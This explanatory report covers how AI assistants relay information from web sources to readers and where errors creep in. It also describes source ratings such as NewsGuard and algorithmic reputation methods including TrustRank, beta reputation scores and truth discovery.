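# Reputation and trust infrastructure for AI assistants that relay information

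## How an assistant passes information from a source to a reader

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples, and search engines such as Google and Bing now show similar answers above their results. An assistant's language model learned from text that stops at some date, so for anything recent the assistant usually searches the web, reads part of what it finds and writes a reply with links to the pages it used. It is then relaying information that someone else, perhaps a newspaper or a ministry, found out and published.

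The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call an assistant their main source of news. The chapter is part of the institute's yearly Digital News Report, and the University of Oxford says almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered the report's online survey. Press Gazette, a trade publication, noted from the same data that use had doubled to 12% in Greece but was not rising in the UK and US.

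News is only part of the information people get from AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a separate nine-country survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). In that survey, 38% of respondents had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% two years earlier. 57% had seen an AI-written answer in a search engine, many of them presumably without asking for one.

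### From a question to an answer

Suppose a water company finds bacteria in a town's supply and tells everyone to boil tap water. Five days later, it publishes a notice that tests have come back clean in the northern districts and people there may drink from the tap again, but people in the southern districts should keep boiling their water. A resident of a southern district asks an assistant whether the water is safe now.

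The first error can occur in the source, before the assistant reads it. A laboratory may have mislabelled a sample, or a company may have updated its notice an hour ago and left the old one online.

The assistant then turns the resident's question into searches. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of work: the system rewrites or splits the question, fetches candidate pages and re-ranks them, filters or compresses their text, and writes a short answer with citations. In the fetching step, called retrieval, the program searches for pages and gives their text to the language model, which can refer to it while writing.

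*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the step-by-step logs of such systems to see where they fail. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test built around hard-to-find facts, the most common problem was a vague or badly aimed search query, which occurred in 47 runs with MiroThinker-30B and 41 with GPT-5-mini. For the resident, a search without a date could return the original warning, or a notice about another town of the same name.

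A search returns titles, addresses and snippets of a line or two, so the assistant has to open a page to read the rest. Some websites block automated reading, and these blocks stopped about 8% of all steps in the MiroThinker runs. If a local paper blocks the assistant, the answer may rest on another site's rewrite of the paper's story.

Next the assistant picks the passages it will use. In 20 of the 100 runs, GPT-5-mini relied on snippets without opening the page. A snippet of the water notice might contain the words "may drink from the tap again" but not mention districts. In another 20 runs, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence. MiroThinker stopped early less often, but in 12 runs it overlooked useful evidence it had already fetched.

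Then it writes. Yu and colleagues examined this step in two systems that produce long reports, with 100 tasks each. One system put claims into its reports that the gathered evidence did not support in 25 cases, the other in 80. They also passed over contradictions between sources, or leaned too heavily on one source, in 10 and 23 cases. Here the assistant might drop the word "northern", or fill a gap with something it learned in training about how long boil notices usually last. (Another language model, GPT-5, did the judging, and newer models have overtaken all the ones in the study. The counts are a better guide to where errors arise than to how many a current assistant makes.)

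The citations are small links attached to sentences. A link can lead to a page that does not support the sentence, or to one that supports it but was not used to produce it, which is a failure of citation faithfulness. The resident then either opens the notice and sees the word "northern", or accepts the answer without opening it and may drink the water.

### The arithmetic of a relay

Suppose the source is right with probability 0.9, the assistant picks the right passage with probability 0.95, and its summary of that passage is accurate with probability 0.8. The claim then arrives intact with probability

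0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684,

or about 68% of the time. No single step looks alarming, and nearly one claim in three is still lost or damaged. The numbers are made up for illustration, though the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC have measured real error rates in assistants' news answers. The weakest step matters most. A perfect source would lift the result only to 76%, a perfect summary to 85.5%.

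Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that failures at each step are independent. The assistant must be equally likely to find the right passage whether the source is right or wrong, and the accuracy of the summary must not depend on either. This assumption is doubtful because a story with many conditions and exceptions is harder to report, find and summarize correctly, so failures will tend to fall on the same questions. This overlap raises the overall share of claims that reach the reader correctly, because several failures can fall on one claim rather than on separate claims. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 65%, if no claim is affected by more than one failure, to 80%, if all failures at the other steps fall on claims that the summary also gets wrong. Because failures cluster on difficult questions, the average also overstates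 how often claims on those questions come through correctly.

Some failures don't belong in the multiplication. On GAIA, a test of multi-step questions, Yu and colleagues found that only 28% of MiroThinker's individual steps ran without a technical fault. It took about 42 steps per question and still answered 63% of the questions correctly. A failed search usually returns an error message or an empty page, so the program can try something else. The multiplication describes only losses that produce no error message, such as a dropped "northern".

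Deep research agents make the chain longer. They run many searches, often with several cooperating models, and write a long cited report. Simple retrieval fetches once and then writes, while a deep research agent plans, reads, keeps notes, and revises the plan based on what it finds. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator model splits the question into tasks, reader models extract cited snippets from pages, an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, and a writer composes the final report from the mini-reports. A claim is therefore rewritten three times before the user sees it. If each rewriting kept the claim accurate 80% of the time, the 68% would fall to about 44%.

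The same loop also gives the agent chances to look again and find a second page that contradicts the first, so that forecast is too gloomy. But a second look helps only if the agent notices the contradiction, and the logs include cases where agents missed one.

### One voice in place of many

An ordinary search results page for the resident's question would list the company's notice, the local paper's story and a neighbourhood forum. Each entry names its source and has a headline, and often a date. The search engine has already selected and ranked the entries, so the list isn't neutral either. But the reader still decides how much to trust each source, and most people would weigh a forum post differently from a laboratory result.

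An assistant weighs the sources for the reader and writes a single paragraph in an even tone. A forum's guess and a laboratory's finding can end up in the same sentence. The publisher's name appears only as a link. The assistant may leave out the date, words like "unconfirmed", and the fact that two of the pages disagreed. Source laundering occurs when a weak claim reaches the reader in the assistant's authoritative voice, without the signs of its weakness.

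### Relying on people who know more

Philosophers were asking how anyone can reasonably believe things second-hand well before there were AI assistants. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from the observation that most of us believe smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it. Instead, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons concern whether A has done the necessary inquiry, which B may be unable to follow. Hardwig thought this was rational, and that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs. Scientists also rely on each other in this way, and one of the paper's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that no single person could have carried out.

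So there is nothing wrong with relaying information. Hardwig also allowed for longer chains, in which one person relies on another's judgement of a third. With an assistant, the reader relies on the assistant's judgement of the source. It follows that the chain must end with someone who holds the evidence, which rules out a page that copied a rumour from another page. The assistant also needs good reasons for relying on the source, and a high search ranking is a weak one.

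Hardwig called the layman's trust blind, at least in part. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that too pessimistic, and asked what evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree. The paper lists five kinds:

- the arguments the experts give for their own view and against the rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
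- evidence of interests and biases
- past track records

How much of this is left when an assistant does the reading?

Readers lose much of their ability to judge an argument when an assistant summarizes it. Goldman's novice cannot judge the technical premises but can watch a debate and notice that one side answers every objection while the other does not. A reader of a summary sees only what the assistant reports of the debate. Goldman also warned that a quick, smooth manner is a poor sign of expertise, and assistants write smoothly about everything. According to the Reuters Institute, 42% of people who use assistants for news ask follow-up questions, but the answers come from the assistant rather than the expert.

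Agreement suffers too, for a reason Goldman worked out with probabilities. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the events that a first and a second outlet report it. Learning that both did so should multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose an outlet would report that the boil notice is over with probability 0.9 if it is over and 0.1 if it is not. Its report multiplies the odds that the notice is over by 9. A second, equally reliable outlet with its own reporter at the laboratory brings the factor to 81. But if the second outlet reprints 80% of what the first one runs, whether true or false, its report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and adds no evidence. Additional outlets therefore strengthen a claim only if they are at least partly independent. When an answer merges five pages into "several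 outlets report", the reader can't tell whether they are.

The other three kinds remain more available to the reader because they depend mainly on knowing who the source is. A reader who sees the publisher's name can look up its credentials or ask who funds it. Funding can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. These checks require the assistant to name its sources and the reader to look them up. A third of the people who use assistants for news also ask them to assess how reliable a source is, which is circular because the assistant then provides the third-party appraisal of sources it relies on itself.

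Goldman thought track records were perhaps the novice's best evidence about an expert. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can check it by waiting for the outcome. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Many of the questions people ask assistants can also be checked later, some within a day. If somebody kept an assistant's answers and scored them later, the assistant could in principle build a track record, even on subjects its readers know nothing about.

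### Trusted and trustworthy

Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and the same distinction applies to assistants throughout what follows. A channel is *trusted* when people rely on it, which is what surveys measure. It is *trustworthy* when what it passes on is right often enough to justify that reliance for the purpose at hand.

Few people trust news from AI assistants, but trust is much higher among those who use them. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The chatbot figure was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. In the nine-country survey, Simon reports, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted the answers. Convenience seems to attract more people than reliability does, since 64% named faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21%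 said they got more reliable information from it than from elsewhere.

The gap between users and non-users could come from users' experience with assistants. It could just as well exist because people who already trusted assistants were the ones who started using them, and a single round of questions cannot separate the two explanations. Experience is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a wrong answer often has no visible consequence. A resident of the southern districts who drank the water and did not fall ill would have no reason to think the assistant had got anything wrong.

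## Source ratings made by people and organisations

Goldman's list of evidence for novices included appraisals by third parties, and several organisations now appraise news outlets professionally. They produce source ratings, which are people's judgements of an outlet's reliability against stated criteria. These ratings suit machines well because a program that has fetched a page can look up the site's web address in a table and get a number back without understanding the page's subject.

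### How NewsGuard arrives at a score

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard, a New York company, in 2018. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NewsGuard has rated 38,742 sources, of which 12,765 are websites. The others include podcasts and television programmes.

An analyst trained as a journalist reads the site, finds out who owns and finances it, and marks it pass or fail on nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives their weights:

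| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

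A site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none. If a criterion doesn't apply, the site gets all of them, so a site with no advertising gets full points for labelling advertising. Satire sites and platforms that mainly host unvetted posts get a written description but no score, so a lookup returns no number for many forums.

If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the NewsGuard analyst asks it for comment. Relevant replies go into the "Nutrition Label", the written explanation behind the score. At least one senior editor and both chief executives read the label before publication. An outlet that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes and links to from the label, but NewsGuard makes the final decision.

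NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable and gives a stronger warning for those below 40. It calls sites that score from 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions" and those from 75 to 99 "generally credible".

The weights have some odd consequences. A site with hidden owners, disguised advertising, no named editor and no bylines loses all 25 points for transparency and can still score 75, which makes it generally credible. A site that fails the first criterion, on false content, will often fail the second too, because NewsGuard lists the one failure as a possible reason for the other. If it passed everything else it would score 60. So would a truthful site that never corrected its mistakes, mixed opinion into its news, and concealed both its owners and its advertising. (In practice a site that publishes many falsehoods probably leaves them uncorrected as well, which would take it below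 60.)

An assistant could tell these two sites apart if it received the separate marks, but not from the total alone. NewsGuard advertises a database that contains each rated publisher's mark on every criterion, its total score, and more than 30 other fields of descriptive data. The company sells a browser extension to individuals and licenses the database to other companies.

### Other raters, and who uses them

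The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, certifies how an outlet works and does not grade what it publishes. The outlet publishes its answers to standard questions about its ownership, income, editorial rules and corrections, and an outside auditor then checks them. A certified outlet can still print a false story, though it should have a procedure for correcting one. NewsGuard's method overlaps with this, since 37.5 of its 100 points go to corrections and disclosure.

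Media Bias/Fact Check rates political bias and factual reporting separately. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) describes its seven-step political scale, which runs from extreme left through least biased to extreme right. Its factual reporting scale has 10 points, and higher scores are worse. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low" factual reporting. NewsGuard's scale runs the other way, so a program that combined the two without reversing one would favour the least reliable sites.

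It is easier to find public evidence that search or AI companies show such ratings to readers than that they use them to rank sources. MediaPost's *500 Websites Improved Trust Practices Through Rating Process* reported an early deal under which Microsoft offered NewsGuard as an optional extension in its Edge browser. The extension shows scores to people, which is not evidence that Microsoft's search engine or assistant ranks pages by them. Even a licence for the data would not show how much weight the scores carried in an answer.

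Researchers describe their use of ratings more fully. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used NewsGuard's March 2025 scores to judge the sites that web-searching models cite. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) used combined human ratings as the correct answers for a machine classifier. A classifier built this way can repeat the raters' mistakes on outlets that no person has rated.

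### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The sets came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating firm Ad Fontes Media, a group of professional fact-checkers, an academic compilation, and the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites.

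Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which means that a straight-line fit to one set accounts for between about 10% and 74% of the variation in the other. The Iffy index fits the others poorly, partly because it lists only bad sites and the researchers gave every unlisted site a perfect score of 1. The conspiracy site What Does It Mean therefore got full marks, although Media Bias/Fact Check rated it 0.11 and the fact-checkers rated it zero.

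Lin and colleagues then combined the sets. They first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. Many were missing, because the fact-checkers had rated only 60 domains and Ad Fontes 283. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the scores with the most variation, which captured 68% of the total variation. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because their terms forbid using them in public aggregates, but the results with them were very similar.

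The raters mostly agree on the order of outlets but much less on their scores. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the left-wing site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Breitbart, on the right, got 0.50 from NewsGuard and 0.18 from the fact-checkers. These gaps matter when a study or rater applies a fixed cutoff. Breitbart's 50 out of 100 is unreliable by NewsGuard's cutoff of 60, but the Bluesky study counted only sites at 30 or below as low-credibility.

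In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) warn against labelling sources as either trustworthy or untrustworthy for a similar reason. NewsGuard used to show a red or green mark beside links but replaced it with a numerical score, according to its *Note to Users*.

By Goldman's reasoning, a second rater's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that its judgement is independent of the first's. Raters who read the same fact-checks, or share a newsroom's idea of good practice, could make the same mistakes, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all the sets would remain in their combined score. The Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* presents the work of Lühring and colleagues as adding to these findings. However, Jana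 Lasser co-wrote both the Lin and Lühring papers and compiled one of the six sets, so the newer study is not a fully independent check.

### Objections to the ratings

Conservative critics say that NewsGuard marks down outlets for their politics. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, and notes in its complaint that it scores Fox News above MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos. NewsGuard chose those pairs itself, so they prove little on their own. The combined score of Lin and colleagues, which excludes NewsGuard's ratings, provides a partial check. It also puts the Daily Caller ahead of Daily Kos, by 0.47 to 0.41, but it puts MSNBC ahead of Fox News, by 0.59 to 0.53. NewsGuard therefore rated Fox News more favourably relative to MSNBC than the other raters did.

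The Complexity Science Hub's researchers suggest that sites at the political edges score low because smaller, strongly partisan sites tend to lack editorial procedures and transparency, both of which earn points from NewsGuard. This would lower their average scores even if no analyst marked down an opinion. A critic can still object that the criteria favour outlets organised like traditional newsrooms. For example, publications that withhold writers' names because their journalists are in danger lose five points, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of the system.

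Using one score for a whole outlet is harder to defend, and Lin and colleagues do so only on grounds of cost. They write that outlets rarely, perhaps never, produce content of uniform quality, and that poor sites often reprint good news agency copy, but they argue that nobody can afford to have professionals check every article. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) also calls article-level labels preferable, but uses outlet-level ones because tens of thousands of articles are too many to rate by hand.

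Coverage looks wide or narrow depending on the measure. NewsGuard says that the publishers it rates account for more than 95% of online engagement with news. In the Bluesky study, its ratings covered about 16% of the posts that contained a link, and those of Media Bias/Fact Check covered 13.6%. The two claims are compatible because the links could lead anywhere, including to shops and videos. An assistant searches the same mix of pages, so it will probably also find many that have no rating.

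Lühring and colleagues thought NewsGuard's coverage seemed complete for the United States and Germany, but that doesn't show it is complete for other countries. According to Complexity Science Hub, NewsGuard picks the most-used news sites from web-traffic data, and its teams in each country add smaller ones. A village paper or minority-language outlet is therefore more likely to be unrated. An assistant must then decide how to treat a missing score. Counting it as a bad score would bury small outlets, but counting it as a good one would repeat the Iffy problem.

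Ratings can also go out of date. NewsGuard updates them periodically, and a site that stops publishing corrections can go 12 months before that counts against it. Lühring and colleagues found the scores stable over time, which could mean that outlets seldom change or that raters are slow to notice when they do. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. This is a benefit if it means better corrections, but a site can also gain points by naming its owner and labelling its advertisements without changing its reporting.

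Some outlets have sued over their ratings. The left-leaning Consortium News sued NewsGuard in 2023 over the low rating it received, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025. NewsGuard quotes the ruling as calling the disputed statements "non-actionable expressions of opinion". Treating ratings as opinions gives raters useful legal protection, and it also describes the ratings fairly.

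### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard's largest legal fight is with the US government, and it began over advertisers' use of the ratings to keep their ads off certain sites. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and soon its chairman, wrote that NewsGuard had led collusive boycotts to censor conservative and independent media, possibly in breach of antitrust law. On May 20, 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including those on its methods, ratings and customers.

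That September the FTC also finalised the terms on which the advertising group Omnicom could buy its rival Interpublic. The merged company may not make agreements that steer advertising by political or ideological viewpoint. After comments from Newsmax (a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating) and others, the FTC defined such viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards.

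NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling both measures retaliation for protected speech. It said its share of the market for such advertising tools was under 0.1%, too small for an antitrust case, and that its legal costs were nearing 30% of its revenue from that business.

*Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, written by Ferguson, gives the FTC's side. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had agreed to withhold advertising, and NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of demands still outstanding. The Omnicom order did not name NewsGuard. Ferguson wrote that any investigation brings legal costs, and that NewsGuard had not shown that the demand changed anything it published.

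NewsGuard could point to a similar case, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), in which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a ruling that had blocked an FTC demand to another media watchdog.

UPI reported that in April 2026 the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing. They accepted terms like Omnicom's, with an exception for advertisers who explicitly ask for such screening. The FTC then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying it was no longer necessary. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* records that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, finding no irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed.

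The FTC has since obtained a similar order against Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such terms. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger terms had caused.

These orders bind advertising agencies and do not stop search or AI companies from using ratings, but technology companies have also faced pressure. Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple in November 2024 about a "censorship cartel" that he said included NewsGuard, and Senator Ted Cruz pressed Microsoft to renounce its support for NewsGuard. An assistant that relied on one rater would be exposed to that pressure and to the loss of the rater's income.

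### From the outlet to the article

An outlet's score measures its practices, so a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of its articles are true. To turn the score into a probability that an assistant could use when judging an article, someone would have to check a sample of claims from outlets with similar scores, preferably on the same topic, and count how many were right. The result would be a base rate, the chance that a claim is right before anyone looks at the particular article.

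The content of an article can then change that figure substantially. In the example of the town with the boil notice, suppose 98% of a highly rated regional paper's reports on such matters are right, against 60% for a poorly rated neighbourhood site. The odds that a report is right are then 49 to 1 for the paper and 1.5 to 1 for the site. The paper's article mentions no districts. If that omission is ten times as common in wrong reports as in right ones, the article's odds fall to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%. The neighbourhood site reproduces the company's notice in full and links to the original. If that is 20 times as common in right reports as in wrong ones, its odds rise to 30 to 1, or 97%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an assistant that always preferred the higher-rated outlet could choose the article less likely to be right.

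## Computing a source's reliability from links, agreement and past claims

Professional raters will never review most of the web. NewsGuard has scored fewer than 13,000 websites, while the search engine AltaVista had already indexed 31 million in 2003. A program can still estimate an unrated site's reliability from public evidence: the links that lead to it, the accuracy of its past claims, and how far other sources or readers agree with it. People can fake all of this evidence, and how hard it is to fake matters as much as the program's formula.

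### Links

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. Votes count for more when they come from pages that have many votes themselves. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page p as

$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

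The sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.04 and two links passes 0.85 × 0.04/2 = 0.017 to each page it links to. Every page also gets a small fixed amount, 0.15/N, even if no page links to it. The program starts from equal scores and applies the formula about 20 times, by which point the order of the pages has settled.

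Spammers can exploit the fixed amount that every page receives. If someone sets up 1,000 empty pages, each with a single link to a target page, the target receives 85% of each page's fixed amount on top of its own, so it scores 851 times as much as a page with no incoming links.

TrustRank gives the fixed amount only to a few "seed" pages that a person has examined and approved. In the formula, 1/N becomes d(p), which divides a total of 1 among the seeds and is zero for every other page. All trust therefore starts at a seed, shrinks by 15% at each link and splits among the links on a page. The 1,000 empty pages have no trust to pass on unless a page with some trust links to them.

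Gyöngyi and colleagues give an example of a web with seven pages, of which pages 1 to 4 are good and 5 to 7 are spam. An expert examines pages 2, 4 and 5, and approves 2 and 4. The final scores, from page 1 to page 7, are 0, 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.05. Page 1 is good but scores 0 because no page links to it. Page 5 is spam but scores higher than page 3, which is good, because the approved page 4 links to page 5.

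They then tried the method on AltaVista's 31 million sites. One of the researchers examined 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable body such as a government, a university or a company. The team divided the sites into 20 groups by score and checked a sample by hand. Almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second-highest PageRank group were spam, compared with virtually none in the top five TrustRank groups. The same researcher chose the seeds and judged the sample, which the team acknowledges could bias the result. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links and so got a TrustRank score of zero, as a new village paper probably would.

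To cheat TrustRank, a spammer needs a link from a trusted page. The spammer can post one on an unmoderated message board or build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that also contain hidden links to spam. Honest people link to the manuals, and those links pass trust on to the spam. Spammers also got sites onto the list of candidate seeds. The program proposed sites from which a reader could reach many others, and many of the top candidates were spammers' copies of a large web directory.

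In this work, a "good" site is one that nobody built to deceive search engines, so a sincere newspaper that gets its facts wrong would count as good. People link to pages that amuse or anger them as well as to pages they believe, and some links are automatic. Its sample included advertising sites that owed their high PageRank entirely to automatic banner links. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google compared PageRank with an estimate of each site's factual accuracy in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) and found almost no relation between the two. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The team also judged 85 sites trustworthy after checking samples of their facts by hand, but only 20 of these had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

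### Past claims

Accuracy is easier to estimate when somebody has checked a source's earlier claims. The obvious measure is the share that proved right, but by that measure a source with two correct claims out of two (100%) beats one with 18 out of 20 (90%), which seems too generous to the newcomer. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a better one for online marketplaces. For a source with s claims right and f wrong, the estimate is

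$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

as if every source began with one right claim and one wrong claim on its record. The source with 18 of 20 gets 19/22, or 0.86, and the newcomer gets 3/4, or 0.75. A source with no record at all gets 0.5.

The formula gives the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible level of accuracy is after the count, if all levels were equally plausible before it. Here the two sources' curves imply a chance of about 34% that the newcomer is the more reliable one. An assistant that stored only the means, 0.86 and 0.75, could not tell how uncertain the comparison is.

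The plain version assumes that a source's chance of being right never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Newspapers change owners and lose their specialist reporters, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor. Before each new claim, the program multiplies both running totals by a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate for the source that was right on 18 of 20 claims falls from 0.86 to 0.73 if its two errors were its most recent claims, and rises to 0.88 if they were its first. This factor also limits the total weight of evidence to 10 claims, so a source that was always right could not get above 11/12, or 0.92, however long its record.

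Someone still has to mark the claims right or wrong. If readers do it, fake accounts can too. Fifty new accounts that each report one correct claim would lift an unknown source from 0.50 to 51/52, or 0.98. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many. Jøsang and Ismail's formulas can discount each report according to the rater's own record. If a rater with eight good marks and no bad ones vouches for ten correct claims, those claims count as only four, and reports from a rater with no record add nothing.

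The fake accounts can respond by rating each other. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by praising one another and partly through honest sales. Mutual praise has little effect if all trust has to start with raters whom someone has independent reason to trust, like TrustRank's seeds. The honest sales are harder to deal with, because they were real. In the same way, a site could report 98 of 100 football results correctly, get a reliability estimate of 0.97, and then use it to make one lie about a bank believable. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving high-value transactions more weight. For claims, that would mean weighting them by how much harm an error could do, and estimating reliability separately for football and finance.

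A source can also escape a bad record by changing its name. New sources start with an estimate of 0.5, so any source that has fallen below that does better under a new name. Starting newcomers lower would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize honest new outlets.

### Agreement between sources

Nobody has checked most of the claims on the web, so truth discovery methods estimate the accuracy of claims and sources together. TruthFinder was an early example, and Google's Knowledge-Based Trust works on the same principle. Such a method gives every source the same starting accuracy, often 0.8, and then repeats two steps. It estimates how likely each claim is to be true from the accuracy of the sources that make it, then updates each source's accuracy based on its claims.

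1. It calculates how probable each answer to a question is. An answer's weight is the product, over all the sources that give it, of nA/(1 − A), where A is a source's current accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. Dividing each weight by the total for all the answers turns it into a probability.
2. It sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers that source has given.

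Suppose the Gazette, the Herald and the Post report on four yes-or-no questions. All three agree on the first. On the second and third, the Gazette and the Herald agree and the Post contradicts them. Only the Gazette and the Post cover the fourth, and they disagree. Every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8, which gives it a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the fourth question is a tie in the first round. But the Post's answers to the second and third questions have a probability of only 0.2 each, so its accuracy drops to 0.47, compared with 0.77 for the Gazette. In the second round, the probability that the Gazette is right on the fourth question rises to 0.79, and further rounds widen the gap between the two papers.

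Nobody has looked up any facts in this example, so if the Post was right all along and the other two were wrong, the program has lowered its rating of the best source. The methods work when accurate sources agree more often than inaccurate ones do. This is usually a reasonable assumption, because accurate sources give the same answer and inaccurate ones can often be wrong in many different ways.

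Dong and colleagues applied the idea to 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from over two billion web pages. Many of the errors came from the extraction programs, not the pages. In an example from the paper, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but misreadings by the weaker programs produce 12 votes for each. The Google model therefore estimates separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true. An assistant that kept records on its sources would need to do the same, or it would blame pages for its own misreadings.

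The team could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They checked 100 of the sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the other 15 had too few facts worth knowing, such as a site about Hindi films that mainly stated that the films were in Hindi. Anyone who wanted a high score could pad a site with trivial facts like these.

### Copying

Truth discovery runs into the problem that Goldman found with agreement, because copied reports add no evidence. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and three sources that are each right 70% of the time all say yes. If they worked independently, the probability that they are right is

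$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93$$

If two of them copied the third, it stays at 0.70. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, lists real stories that spread through copying, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

Copying does more damage to truth discovery than to a plain vote. When a copied answer wins, the program raises its reliability estimate for every source that gave it, then gives those sources more weight on the next question. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, reports that in simulations with many copiers, methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than simply counting votes.

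They detect copying through shared mistakes. Two careful sources will share many true answers without any contact. Two sources that give the same wrong answer out of a hundred possible ones have probably not done so by chance, much as a teacher grows suspicious when two pupils make the same strange error. For two sources that share k_t true answers and k_f false ones and differ on k_d, the odds that one copied from the other are

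$$\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d}$$

Here a is the prior probability of copying, ε is the error rate, c is the share of its data that a copier copies, and n is again the number of possible wrong answers. With the values the researchers used for real data (a = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8, n = 100), each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each difference divides them by 5, and each shared false answer multiplies them by 400. Ten shared true answers give a 61% chance of copying, while nine shared true answers and one shared false answer give 99.8%.

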